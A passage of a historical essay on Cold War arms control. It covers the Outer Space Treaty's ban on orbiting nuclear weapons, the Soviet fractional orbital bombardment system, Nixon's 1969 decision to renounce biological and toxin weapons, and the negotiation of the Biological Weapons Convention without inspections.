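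On 5 September, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. He said that doing so was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future, and that nothing would encourage a Soviet programme more than an American one.

### Gromyko's offer and Resolution 1884

American officials raised the idea of keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit with the Soviet Union on 17 October 1962, the day after Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba. Gromyko and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, repeated the earlier Soviet demand that the United States also give up its foreign bases.

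Eleven months later the Soviet Union dropped this condition. The missile crisis had made both governments more eager for agreements. In August 1963 they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. Each side trusted its own instruments to detect violations in all three. The Soviet Union was also using its own spy satellites more and, by that summer, had reversed its attitude to satellite spying.

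Inspection was still a possible obstacle. In September 1963, according to Porteous, the Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev told Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official, that Moscow had been "very wary" of a demand for it. Garthoff, who had been executive secretary of Kennedy's committee, said the United States would not insist on inspection. Gromyko made his public offer soon afterwards, on 19 September. Porteous credits much of the progress to Garthoff's initiative. The timing supports this view, but Garthoff was clarifying a position that Kennedy had approved almost a year earlier, and the Soviet Union already had other reasons to agree.

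American officials then tried to keep the arrangement loose. In the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*, Rusk recalls telling Gromyko that the Soviet draft of a joint declaration looked too formal. The Committee of Principals, a group of senior officials who dealt with arms control, preferred a General Assembly resolution. The American statement supporting it was to leave grounds for reopening the question later, according to the *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8*.

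The United States had proposed the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" instead of "nuclear weapons", apparently because the Defense Department wanted to remain free to orbit nuclear weapons for use against satellites. An *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published records quotes Paul Nitze, who represented the Defense Department when the wording was discussed, as saying that nobody had a clear idea "of why we needed to leave the interpretation open".

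On 17 October 1963, the General Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1884, which called on states not to orbit "nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" or install them on celestial bodies. Mexico's delegation had proposed a full treaty in June, and its ambassador then submitted the resolution.

The United States could only partly check whether other countries were keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit. It could track an object in orbit but could not tell whether it carried a warhead or a camera. Officials accepted the risk because a few hidden bombs would add little to the missiles the Soviet Union already had. One of Kennedy's advisers said there would be reason to worry if 100 to 500 objects appeared in orbit. Rusk wrote in 1963 that "unforeseen events" might one day make further assurance desirable. If orbital bombs had been better weapons, a handful of them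 would have mattered more, and a ban without inspection would have been much harder to accept.

The government also took precautions. In August 1963 Kennedy gave top priority to Program 437, which used Thor missiles with nuclear warheads meant to destroy satellites. It needed 36 hours of tracking data before a launch. Another project, Program 922, would have sent a non-nuclear interceptor close to a suspicious satellite, and planners considered fitting the interceptor with a detector for nuclear material. Program 922 lost its funding during the Vietnam War before it flew any tests.

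### From resolution to treaty

General Assembly resolutions are not binding as treaties are, and by 1965 the approach of the first Moon landings gave the United States a reason to want binding rules. In December Arthur Goldberg, its ambassador to the United Nations, predicted that a treaty would be needed within a few years. Within six weeks a Soviet probe, Luna 9, had landed softly on the Moon and sent back pictures. State Department lawyers worried that people might land there before countries had agreed not to claim territory.

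President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966, and both governments submitted drafts on 16 June. According to Buono, Goldberg later recalled that the two sides agreed on about 80 per cent of the content when talks opened in Geneva in July. Much of the language came from the Antarctic Treaty and the earlier resolutions. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. The United States accepted the wider scope, which did not interfere with its plans.

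Inspection was harder to settle. The Americans wanted "full access at all times" to installations on the Moon, much as the Antarctic Treaty allowed in Antarctica. The Soviets proposed visits "on a basis of reciprocity", which they said would protect people and equipment on the Moon from unsafe interruptions. The American delegation feared that the Soviet Union would stay away from other countries' bases and then argue that nobody could visit its own.

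The other dispute was over ground stations for tracking satellites. The United States had agreements to use such stations in several countries, and the Soviet Union demanded that any country hosting one for a party to the treaty offer the same access to every other party. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which all had such agreements, objected. Rusk told the Soviets that if they insisted, the two superpowers might be the only countries to sign.

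In the autumn the Soviet Union dropped its demand for equal access to tracking stations, and in return the United States accepted reciprocal visits with advance notice. Soviet negotiators had also realised that an equal-access rule might entitle the Americans to put a tracking station on Soviet soil. The General Assembly approved the treaty unanimously in December.

India had asked for more. It called the omission of conventional weapons from the ban "disastrous", but neither superpower was willing to include them.

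At the Senate hearings in March and April 1967, several senators were sceptical of the ban because nobody could inspect for violations. Strom Thurmond of South Carolina said the treaty would be "nothing more than a scrap of paper" to the Soviet Union. Cyrus Vance, speaking for the administration, conceded that the Soviet Union could orbit a small number of nuclear weapons without American knowledge, but said so few would not be a significant threat. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, supported the treaty and expected the United States to step up its satellite reconnaissance and its work on anti-satellite weapons. Five years earlier, the Joint Chiefs had opposed a ban because it might restrict such programmes. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 to 0.

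### What the treaty bans and what it allows

In the first paragraph of Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, the parties undertake "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction. They also agree not to put these weapons on the Moon or any other celestial body, or keep them anywhere else in space.

The second paragraph applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, and carries over the Antarctic rules almost unchanged. It permits only peaceful use and bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, but allows military personnel to take part in research.

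Article IV allows many military uses of space. A state may put a military space station in orbit, because the ban on bases covers only celestial bodies. It may also use satellites to spy, guide weapons or direct troops, put conventional weapons in orbit, and shoot at satellites from the ground. Program 437 remained lawful under Article IV because its nuclear warheads stayed on the ground until launch, although the Limited Test Ban Treaty prevented the United States from testing them in space. States may also design, build or own an orbital bomb, so long as they leave it on the ground.

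Article XII opens all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles on celestial bodies to other parties "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors must give reasonable advance notice so both sides can consult and avoid danger or disruption. The article does not define what reciprocity requires. American officials told the Senate that they could inspect a Soviet Moon base, but a lawyer who criticised the treaty thought the wording let Moscow refuse. No state has built a base on the Moon, so the disagreement has had no practical effect.

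No such right exists in orbit, where the superpowers could most easily have placed a bomb. Article X only requires parties to consider requests to observe one another's launches and flights, on terms the governments concerned must agree on. A party that loses confidence in the arrangement can leave on a year's notice under Article XVI.

### The Soviet orbital missile

While Gromyko was offering to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, Soviet engineers were working on a missile that could put them there. They had begun the first of three designs in March 1961. The *fractional orbital bombardment system*, or FOBS, would send a warhead into low orbit, then fire a braking rocket to bring it down before it completed one orbit.

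FOBS could fly as low as 125 miles, while ordinary missiles climbed to between 600 and 1,200 miles, so American radar would detect it later. It could also approach from the south, behind the warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and England, which faced missiles coming over the Arctic. Khrushchev compared it to a visitor who is expected at the front door and comes in through the window. FOBS would be launched only once, during a war, so it also avoided the cost of keeping many satellites constantly overhead.

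American officials had expected Moscow to claim that Resolution 1884 banned only the orbiting of weapons, so the Soviet Union could still develop orbital rockets, build them and issue them to its forces. They set out this expectation in a paper written some time after December 1965, which the NRO released in 2015.

The Soviet Union had begun flight tests of its fractional orbital bombardment system by December 1965. The first fully successful test came two days before the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature, according to Buono. In November 1967, less than a month after the treaty entered into force, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the press about the weapon. He said it did not violate Article IV because it did not complete an orbit, and that it carried no nuclear warhead in the tests. Some officials at the State Department and NASA disagreed.

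McNamara's point about the incomplete orbit is debatable, because the treaty's phrase "place in orbit" does not require a full circuit, and the missile travelled in an orbit until its braking rocket fired. His point about the warheads is stronger, because Article IV bans objects "carrying nuclear weapons", so an unarmed test would not break it even after several circuits. The Soviet Union kept the warheads in separate storage until 1972, after the tests had ended.

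The Johnson administration also had political reasons for its ruling. McNamara thought FOBS less accurate than ordinary missiles and was preparing a new radar that could detect it. Spurgeon Keeny, who worked for the National Security Council, warned that vague accusations would invite counter-charges and weaken the treaty. The council's staff preferred to treat FOBS as part of the problem of intercontinental missiles, which the treaty did not restrict.

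The Soviet Union kept its promise in Article IV, although it built a weapon that could have broken that promise within hours. It stopped testing the system in 1971 and later abandoned it without ever having orbited a warhead. The treaty may not have been the reason. A Russian military report of 1991 attributed the slowdown to the lack of an effective American missile defence, which reduced the Soviet need for a weapon to get round one.

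### The alleged Russian weapon

In 2024 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, publicly accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, in violation of the Outer Space Treaty. President Vladimir Putin denied it. Russia would not violate Article IV of the treaty, however, until it placed the weapon in orbit.

In April the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban and to call on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia wanted a text against weapons of every kind in space, and India had sought a similar extension in 1966.

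The superpowers readily gave up orbital bombs in the 1960s because missiles did the same job better. That reason is weaker for a bomb meant to destroy satellites, because its targets would also be in orbit, although a missile launched from the ground could also carry a warhead into space. Porteous cites a study by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which found that one small nuclear explosion at high altitude could disable every unprotected satellite in low orbit within weeks to months. About 90 per cent of satellites now fly there, and many commercial ones have little shielding. A country that depends less on satellites than its rivals could see an advantage in such a weapon, even though the explosion would also disable that country's own satellites and those of neutral states.

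The treaty offers no way to settle the accusation, so the United States can present its intelligence and Russia can reject it. Porteous wants states to agree on rules for inspecting one another's satellites in orbit, since spacecraft can now approach and examine each other. She says modern sensors can detect nuclear material at significant distances. But the radiation from a warhead weakens with the square of the distance, so an inspecting satellite would probably have to come close, and the target's owner might mistake the approach for an attack.

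Buono wrote in 2025 that no state had broken the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons. The public record would look the same if someone had placed a single well-hidden bomb in orbit. Vance told the Senate in 1967 that this risk was tolerable.

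## Why did Nixon give up biological weapons in 1969?

The United States began its biological weapons programme in 1942 and had a working arsenal by 1969. In *Biological warfare* (2000), a review in Issues in Science and Technology, the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker describes a stockpile of several agents, some lethal and others meant to cause temporary illness. The Army stored munitions filled with these agents at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas and did its research at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The United States also had stocks of agents for destroying crops. Trials in the Pacific in 1964 had shown that an attack on a whole city's population was feasible.

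The United States had not settled what its biological weapons were for. In October 1969 a secret summary by the National Security Council staff said the country had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on chemical and biological warfare. The United States had renounced the first use of lethal biological weapons, and the armed forces needed the president's permission for any use. The policy on weapons that made people ill or destroyed crops was undefined, and the president could order their first use. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, a collection of official documents, traces this lack of a clear policy to Eisenhower. Roosevelt had wanted chemical weapons only as a deterrent, but Eisenhower let planners consider using both chemical and biological weapons in a general war if the president approved.

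The chemical arsenal was much larger, at about 30,000 tons of agents. Most of it was in the United States, with smaller stocks in West Germany and on the Japanese island of Okinawa.

### Accidents with chemical weapons

In March 1968 the Army tested nerve gas in the open air at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Some drifted out of the test area and killed sheep nearby. Tucker puts the number at about 3,000, and others put it at about 6,000.

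The Army had also been disposing of old chemical munitions by loading them onto ships and sinking the ships. In the spring of 1969 the public learned that the Army planned to send about 27,000 tons more across the country by rail and sink them in the Atlantic. Members of Congress protested, and the National Academy of Sciences advised the Army to destroy most of the munitions by other means.

On 8 July 1969, nerve gas leaked at an American depot on Okinawa, which the United States still governed, exposing more than twenty Americans. When newspapers reported the leak ten days later, many people in Japan learned that the United States kept chemical weapons on the island, and the Defense Department had to promise to remove them.

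The government was also under attack for using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Its forces sprayed herbicides to clear cover and destroy crops. Officials had at first defended tear gas as a humane way to control riots or to spare civilians mixed in with enemy troops. But soldiers had come to use it together with explosives and other lethal weapons, which the council's staff admitted went beyond the published justification. Many governments thought this broke the Geneva Protocol. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the main report of the review that followed, attributed the controversy to the accidents, Vietnam and new arms control proposals.

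None of these events involved a biological weapon. The accidents were warnings about nerve gas, which Nixon would keep. They affected the biological programme because officials, journalists and critics treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject, "CBW".

### Laird's request

On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for an immediate review. Laird wrote that he was increasingly worried about the structure of the programmes, the policy behind them and the government's "public posture". He expected more criticism. The Okinawa leak came ten weeks later, so it added to the pressure on the review but did not start it.

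Kissinger's staff agreed that a study was needed, and Kissinger ordered one on 28 May in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969). He wanted to know what threat other countries' weapons posed, what use American ones would be, how to tell lethal agents from non-lethal ones, and whether to ratify the Geneva Protocol. A committee of officials from several departments, chaired by Ronald Spiers of the State Department, had until 5 September to finish the study.

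The Pentagon missed the deadline. *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, lists a series of memos about the delay, after which Kissinger allowed another month. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the government still had no position. The General Assembly was already debating a Soviet proposal, and Britain had proposed its draft treaty on biological weapons in July.

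The Pentagon eventually answered with two papers that contradicted each other. By the end of October, Laird's civilian office was recommending that the country give up the arsenal and keep only research for defence, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff had not accepted this.

Outside the Pentagon, the President's Science Advisory Committee finished a study in the summer of 1969 that found little military use for biological weapons. The committee wanted the United States to renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. On 22 October, Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, pressed these recommendations on Kissinger in a memo summarised in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). DuBridge agreed with the committee and asked for wide publicity if Nixon accepted its recommendations. He thought past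 inconsistency had left a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy.

### The case for keeping the arsenal

A committee under Kissinger discussed the study for ninety minutes on 30 October. Spiers's group then revised it. The final version of 10 November, as reprinted by Mauroni, sets out the arguments on each side.

The first argument for keeping biological weapons was that they might deter an enemy from using its own, since the United States could reply in kind. Lethal stocks would also give the president another strategic option. Giving the weapons up would be hard to reverse, too. Officials estimated that without a production plant ready to run, the country would need two to three years to make militarily significant quantities again.

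The second group of arguments concerned biological weapons that made people ill without usually killing them. Supporters thought these might help before a landing from the sea, behind enemy lines or against isolated pockets of troops, and that in some circumstances they could be more humane than bombs and shells. The United States also had no effective alternative of this type, because its chemical equivalent did not work well enough to use.

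### The case for giving it up

The council's staff wrote that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They assumed that the weapons could infect people across very large areas, and asked what a president could achieve by ordering such an attack.

The staff thought that retaliating for a germ attack with biological weapons would probably come too late to achieve any military objective. If an enemy attacked an American city with germs, nobody would know at first, because the victims would take time to fall ill and the outbreak might look natural. The government might never find out who was responsible. If it did, it would still have to prepare a counterattack, deliver it and wait for people on the other side to become sick. In an all-out nuclear war, infecting survivors would add little to the destruction. The staff saw better warning devices and public health measures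 as the only useful protection against a secret attack, and neither required a biological arsenal.

A government considering a biological attack on the United States would already have to fear nuclear retaliation, which would be faster and more certain than biological retaliation. Nuclear weapons were therefore a *substitute* for biological weapons, meaning that they did the same military job.

The weapons that only made people ill had little value in retaliation, so the main reason to own them was to use them first, against what the staff called an "unprepared, undefended and unsophisticated enemy", meaning a poor country that could not reply. Most governments, including most American allies, would consider first use illegal. An enemy might also see no difference between a disease meant to disable its soldiers and one meant to kill them, and could respond with something worse.

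Officials disagreed about whether the weapons could be controlled. The staff called them relatively uncontrollable and unreliable. The November report also described control as uncertain, but according to a footnote there, tests had shown that control was possible except in a strategic attack. Control mattered to the armed forces, which would want to know where the disease would spread before using it near their own troops.

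### General Wheeler retreats

On 17 November Kissinger gave Nixon four options: keep a full arsenal, keep only weapons meant to sicken rather than kill, keep only research for both attack and defence, or keep only research for defence. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the last option, and Kissinger recommended it.

When the National Security Council met the next day, General Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, backed away from their case for keeping the arsenal. According to the Office of the Historian, the meeting was mostly about chemical weapons, which the military considered more important. To defend the biological weapons, the Chiefs would have had to oppose the secretary of defense, the State Department and the president's science adviser, and they had trouble explaining how the weapons would be used.

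Nixon announced on 25 November that the United States would renounce biological weapons that "either kill or incapacitate", destroy its stocks and support the aims of the British draft treaty. He would also ask the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol. The documents that Wampler collected also include the plan that Laird sent Nixon the following July. Laird proposed halving the budget for biological research, from about $20 million a year to $10 million, and transferring the Fort Detrick laboratories and the Pine Bluff production plant to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare.

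Nixon's order still permitted research for defence, although the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) claims that all research stopped. Officials agreed that defensive research would require some work on offensive uses, because scientists cannot design a vaccine or an alarm without studying the attack it is meant to counter. The rule on research was therefore less clear than the ban on having weapons. The following summer Michael Guhin, of Kissinger's staff, was still trying to find out whether any of the remaining work had to be secret, and told Kissinger that the Defense Department had not given its view.

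### Why chemical weapons stayed

Nixon promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons first but kept the arsenal for retaliation. The table compares chemical and biological weapons as National Security Council staff and other officials described them in October and November 1969.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Populations, and the crops that feed them | Troops on a battlefield |
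| Speed of effect | Slow, with a further delay before anyone recognises an attack | Very rapid |
| Value of replying in kind | Probably none, because the reply would come too late | Forces the attacker's troops to wear the same cumbersome protective clothing |
| Soviet capability | Poorly known | Better known, and thought to exceed the American capability in Europe |
| Support for keeping an arsenal | The Joint Chiefs alone | Laird's office as well as the Joint Chiefs |
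| Nixon's decision | Renounce them and destroy the stocks | Keep them for retaliation only |

Some officials argued that nuclear weapons could deter a chemical attack too. They suggested that the nuclear threat would be more believable if the United States had no gas to reply with. Supporters of the chemical arsenal answered that a president might not want to start a nuclear war over a gas attack in Germany, and that conventional weapons might not be enough. They also wanted to keep the arsenal to bargain with in later arms control talks.

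Having nuclear weapons as a substitute therefore cannot fully explain why Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones. Officers could describe a battlefield use for chemical weapons, which also had stronger support. Laird's office recommended keeping them and hoped to replace old stocks with safer munitions whose ingredients would mix only on the way to the target.

Laird also worked to separate the two programmes. He told his staff that summer to stop using the term "CBW", and the first decision in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) replaced it with "Chemical Warfare Program" and "Biological Research Program". In December he told other departments that the two kinds of weapon differed in strategic purpose and deterrent value, and that nobody could sensibly plan a joint chemical and biological war. This was reasonable, but it also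 meant that critics could no longer treat nerve gas and germs as one programme to be abolished together.

Tear gas caused the most trouble. The United States could have ratified the Geneva Protocol quickly if it had accepted that the protocol covered tear gas, or had limited tear gas to "humanitarian purposes". The Joint Chiefs and Laird's office opposed the limit. They said the phrase was hard to define and would leave commanders in doubt whenever gas might save their own soldiers at the cost of enemy lives. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought workable rules were possible, such as a ban on using tear gas to support artillery and air strikes. Nixon did not give up tear gas, which American troops were using every week in Vietnam. Biological weapons were much easier to give up because the United States had not used them. In July 1970 Kissinger advised Nixon to tell the Senate that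 the protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides, but to keep this interpretation out of the formal documents, where it would invite objections.

### Which motives mattered?

Tucker later studied the decision with the historian Erin Mahan. They found that Nixon gave up the weapons partly because they had little military value, nuclear weapons could replace them, and few people in government would defend them. By their account, he also wanted to discourage poorer states from acquiring a cheap weapon, protect the chemical arsenal and improve his public image.

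In his earlier review, Tucker was more suspicious of the claim about military value. Nixon had said publicly that biological weapons were unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and could cause global epidemics. Tucker called these reasons "demonstrably false". The field trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably, and none of those in the American stockpile spread from person to person. He thought Nixon was sending other countries a misleading message that such weapons were not worth having.

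The secret papers suggest that low military value was more than a cover story, because officials made the same argument to one another in October and November, when they had no foreign audience to mislead. Tucker's point about the trials also stands. The Army had shown that it could infect a city, but officials doubted that a president who already had nuclear weapons would ever gain anything by doing so. Nixon's public talk of global epidemics exaggerated the danger from the weapons the United States had, though not from every weapon that somebody might build.

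The wish to discourage poorer states is a plausible motive, but harder to document. The council's staff noted in October that virtually any industrial nation could make biological agents, but they were describing the threat and did not offer this as a reason to renounce the arsenal. A rich country with nuclear weapons has an interest in persuading others that cheap weapons of mass destruction are useless, and American officials may have had this in mind without putting it in the summary.

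There is better evidence that Nixon wanted the credit. According to the diary of his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon had Kissinger brief the White House staff the day after the announcement on this and other achievements, and say that Lyndon Johnson could not have managed them. Yet Wampler notes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs. They probably saw it as an easy success at a time of bitter protest over Vietnam. Nixon was meanwhile unwilling to give up multiple warheads for missiles, which had far stronger support in the Pentagon.

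### Matthew Meselson and the scientists

Others give more credit to scientists, above all to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been Kissinger's colleague there. Meselson had helped organise a petition on chemical and biological weapons that over 5,000 scientists signed during Johnson's presidency. The Nixon Foundation says Meselson and Kissinger met by chance at an airport while Kissinger was looking into the subject. The foundation, which exists to honour Nixon, has no obvious reason to exaggerate a critic's part. Wampler also calls Meselson a key critic, and writes that Meselson gave Kissinger studies of the high risk and limited usefulness of biological weapons.

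The timing supports this view, because the arsenal's military weaknesses were not new in 1969. The United States had plenty of nuclear weapons throughout the 1950s, when Eisenhower loosened the policy on biological ones, and through the 1960s, when the Army ran its largest trials. The programme survived all that time without a clear purpose because nobody with enough authority had asked for one. Public criticism, which scientists had done much to create, made Laird ask. Scientists also supplied an answer from inside the government, through the president's advisory committee, before the Pentagon had finished its own.

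Moral revulsion is harder to separate from the other motives. Tucker believes that an old and widespread horror of poison and disease helps explain why countries have so rarely used biological weapons, but he does not say that it moved Nixon. The official papers hardly discuss whether the weapons were wrong. They focus instead on the "political costs" of keeping a full arsenal, which officials thought would be unacceptable. Those costs existed largely because other people found the weapons repugnant. Even officials who felt no horror themselves had to take it into account, and the weapons offered almost no military advantage to outweigh it.

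Kissinger could also accept Meselson's advice without agreeing with him morally. A study showing that a weapon was risky and of little use could persuade an official who cared only about American power. The same scientists probably could not have persuaded Nixon to give up a weapon the Joint Chiefs badly wanted. But without them, the government might well have kept the biological arsenal for years out of habit.

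### Toxins and the bright line

Nixon's announcement left out toxins, which fit neither of his new categories. They come from living organisms but, unlike germs, cannot multiply or spread as an infection. Mauroni mentions a meeting at which a Navy captain from the State Department had to explain to Kissinger what a toxin was and how it differed from a nerve agent.

Within weeks, *The New York Times* reported that departments disagreed about whether the renunciation covered toxins. The American stock of toxins was small, and the Joint Chiefs thought only one, an incapacitating agent, deserved more research. But the Army made its toxins by growing bacteria, as it did for biological weapons. If it continued, other countries might reasonably doubt that Nixon had given up anything.

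On 18 December Guhin advised Kissinger to affirm that toxins were chemicals and to decide their future by how useful they were as chemical weapons. DuBridge agreed that they were chemical agents because, unlike biological agents, they could not reproduce. This definition made scientific sense, but it would have put toxins in the category that Nixon had decided to keep. On 31 December Kissinger ordered a separate study of toxins.

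The departments considered three options. The first, which the Joint Chiefs wanted, was to keep the right to develop and stockpile toxins, whether produced by bacteria or by chemists. The second was to renounce toxins made by biological processes but keep open the option of making them by chemical synthesis. Laird's office leaned this way, and in a memo of 12 February 1970 his deputy, David Packard, supported research into synthetic production, though he acknowledged that the United States did not yet know how to make toxins chemically. The third was to renounce all toxin weapons, however they were made, and keep only defensive research.

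The second option, an apparent compromise, would have been difficult to check. A synthetic toxin and a natural one can be the same substance, so an observer who found a filled shell could not tell whether it was allowed without knowing how the toxin was made, which its owner could misrepresent. The first option had a more immediate problem. Chemists could not yet make toxins, so the Army would have had to keep a plant for growing bacteria to supply a "chemical" arsenal, and from outside the plant would have looked much like one for making biological weapons.

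Meselson also argued the question in a paper, "What Policy for Toxins?", which is listed in the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. He circulated it privately in January, and a member of Congress had it printed in the *Congressional Record* in February. Kissinger's advice changed during the review. Nixon chose the strictest option, which the White House announced on 14 February. A formal order six days later renounced the production, stockpiling and use of toxin weapons made by either method, even in retaliation.

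Nixon gave up very little by choosing the third option. The stock was small, the synthetic version did not exist, and the armed forces had only a limited interest in the rest. He also avoided having to explain to a sceptical public why a poison made by bacteria was not a biological weapon. As with peaceful explosions in Antarctica, compliance was easier to judge under a complete ban than under one that depended on purpose or origin.

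In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church found that the CIA had kept a small store of toxins and biological agents, including shellfish poison, in apparent violation of Nixon's orders. The committee held public hearings on how the material had escaped destruction. Nixon's orders made an exception only for defensive research. If he had kept toxins as chemical weapons, the agency could have argued that the poison belonged to a permitted reserve.

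## How did Nixon's decision become a treaty without inspections, and who broke it?

Nixon's orders bound only the American government, and a later president could have reversed them. Britain had already proposed a treaty that would bind other countries. Fred Mulley, a minister at the British Foreign Office, presented a draft convention against biological warfare in Geneva on 10 July 1969, according to CBW Events, a research service that follows chemical and biological arms control. Britain gave up little by proposing a ban. It had already ended its own biological weapons programme without announcing it, perhaps in the late 1950s, according to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland.

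### One treaty or two

The British draft covered only biological weapons. Earlier disarmament plans had treated them together with chemical weapons, and the Soviet Union wanted to keep it that way. On 19 September 1969, it and its allies offered the General Assembly a draft that banned both. Their representative pointed out that the Geneva Protocol had covered the two together, and warned that a separate treaty on biological weapons might intensify the chemical arms race. Many non-aligned countries agreed.

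The United States supported Britain. Its delegates argued that states which kept gas as a deterrent would not give it up without reliable assurance that others had done the same. In July 1970 the NATO countries were still telling the conference that chemical weapons presented "far greater verification problems", according to The Press' *Germ Warfare Britain Accepts U.S. Amendment* (1970).

This argument about verification was weaker than it sounded, because a secret biological programme is at least as easy to hide as a chemical one. The equipment that grows microbes for a weapon can also grow them for a vaccine. Western governments thought biological weapons had little military value, so they could accept a ban that they could not check. A separate treaty also suited the United States, which had just decided to keep its chemical arsenal. The Soviet complaint had some force, since the convention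 against chemical weapons came only in 1993.

On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies abruptly gave way and submitted a draft covering only biological weapons and toxins. The American and Soviet delegations then worked out a common text. On 5 August each side submitted its own copy, identical except for the title, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*.

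It is still not clear why Moscow changed its mind. Relations with Washington were improving, and the Soviet Union could gain a treaty and some goodwill without admitting inspectors. But Soviet leaders were considering a much larger biological weapons programme at about the same time, and they may have dropped the link to chemical weapons because they already meant to cheat. No available document shows this. The programme was so secret that the diplomats in Geneva may have known nothing about it.

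The General Assembly endorsed the convention on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the international controls were inadequate. China, which had not taken part in the negotiations, called the treaty a "sham" for leaving out chemical weapons. The convention opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 10 April 1972.

The United States then took almost three years to ratify the convention. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee delayed it until they could settle whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides, a question that had also troubled Nixon's officials in 1969. The Ford administration revived both the convention and the protocol in late 1974, and the Senate approved them unanimously on 16 December. The convention entered into force on 26 March 1975, after twenty-two governments had ratified it, including those of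 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States.

### A test of purpose

Under Article I, each party promises "never in any circumstances" to develop, make, store, acquire or keep germs or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people against an attack, justifies both the kind and the amount. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents in war or for other hostile purposes.

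The convention therefore lists no forbidden organisms and sets no limits on quantity. A laboratory may keep a small amount of a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine, but a government could not give a peaceful explanation for storing tons of it. The lack of a list has helped the treaty keep up with biology, because Article I also covers organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972. It covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which closed the loophole for synthetic toxins that Nixon's officials had argued about two years earlier.

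But a test of purpose is hard to apply, because a visitor to a laboratory can count its fermenters without learning what the government means to do with them. Tuzmukhamedov (2021), a Russian professor of international law who wrote an introduction to the convention for the United Nations, notes that the convention defines "peaceful purposes" only by example. The convention also permits research on defence against biological weapons, which can resemble research on the weapons themselves.

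Article II gave each party nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy its stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes. The heads of all American federal departments and agencies certified full compliance as of 26 December 1975. The treaty did not require any government to prove its compliance to anyone else.

A party that suspects another of cheating can consult it under Article V. If that fails, it can complain under Article VI to the UN Security Council, which may start an investigation. All parties promise to cooperate. But Britain, China, France, the Soviet Union (now Russia) and the United States can each veto the Council's decisions, so any of them could block an inquiry into its own conduct or an ally's.

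### Why there were no inspectors

Other arms control agreements of the period had some means of checking compliance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relied on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the Latin American treaty against nuclear weapons set up its own agency. The superpowers checked their 1972 missile limits by counting each other's silos with satellites, but satellite images could not show what was growing inside a Soviet laboratory.

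The United States no longer had its main reason to insist on inspection, because Nixon had renounced the arsenal without asking for anything in return and the Army was already destroying it. If the United States had refused to sign a treaty without inspections, it would still have had no biological weapons, and the Soviet Union would not even have promised to give up its own. American officials also expected to deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so they thought they could tolerate some Soviet cheating.

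The Soviet Union still objected to foreign inspectors on its territory. Britain, for its part, had never thought that full verification was technically possible.

The British draft contained more than the final treaty. American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to the US Congress by a historian of the subject (Leitenberg, 2014). Hansard (1971), the British parliamentary record, helps explain the second change. That November, a member asked whether the government would try to restore an automatic investigation by the UN Secretary-General whenever a state complained that it had been attacked with biological weapons. The minister, Joseph Godber, replied that the new text covered "much the same ground" as the British one, although it came directly from the Soviet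 draft of March.

An automatic investigation would have bypassed the veto and made false accusations riskier. The Soviet Union had been accusing the United States of germ warfare since 1949, and Leitenberg calls all these charges fabrications. But an investigator who arrived after an attack would probably not have discovered a country that secretly made weapons without using them, as the Soviet Union went on to do.

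### The Soviet programme

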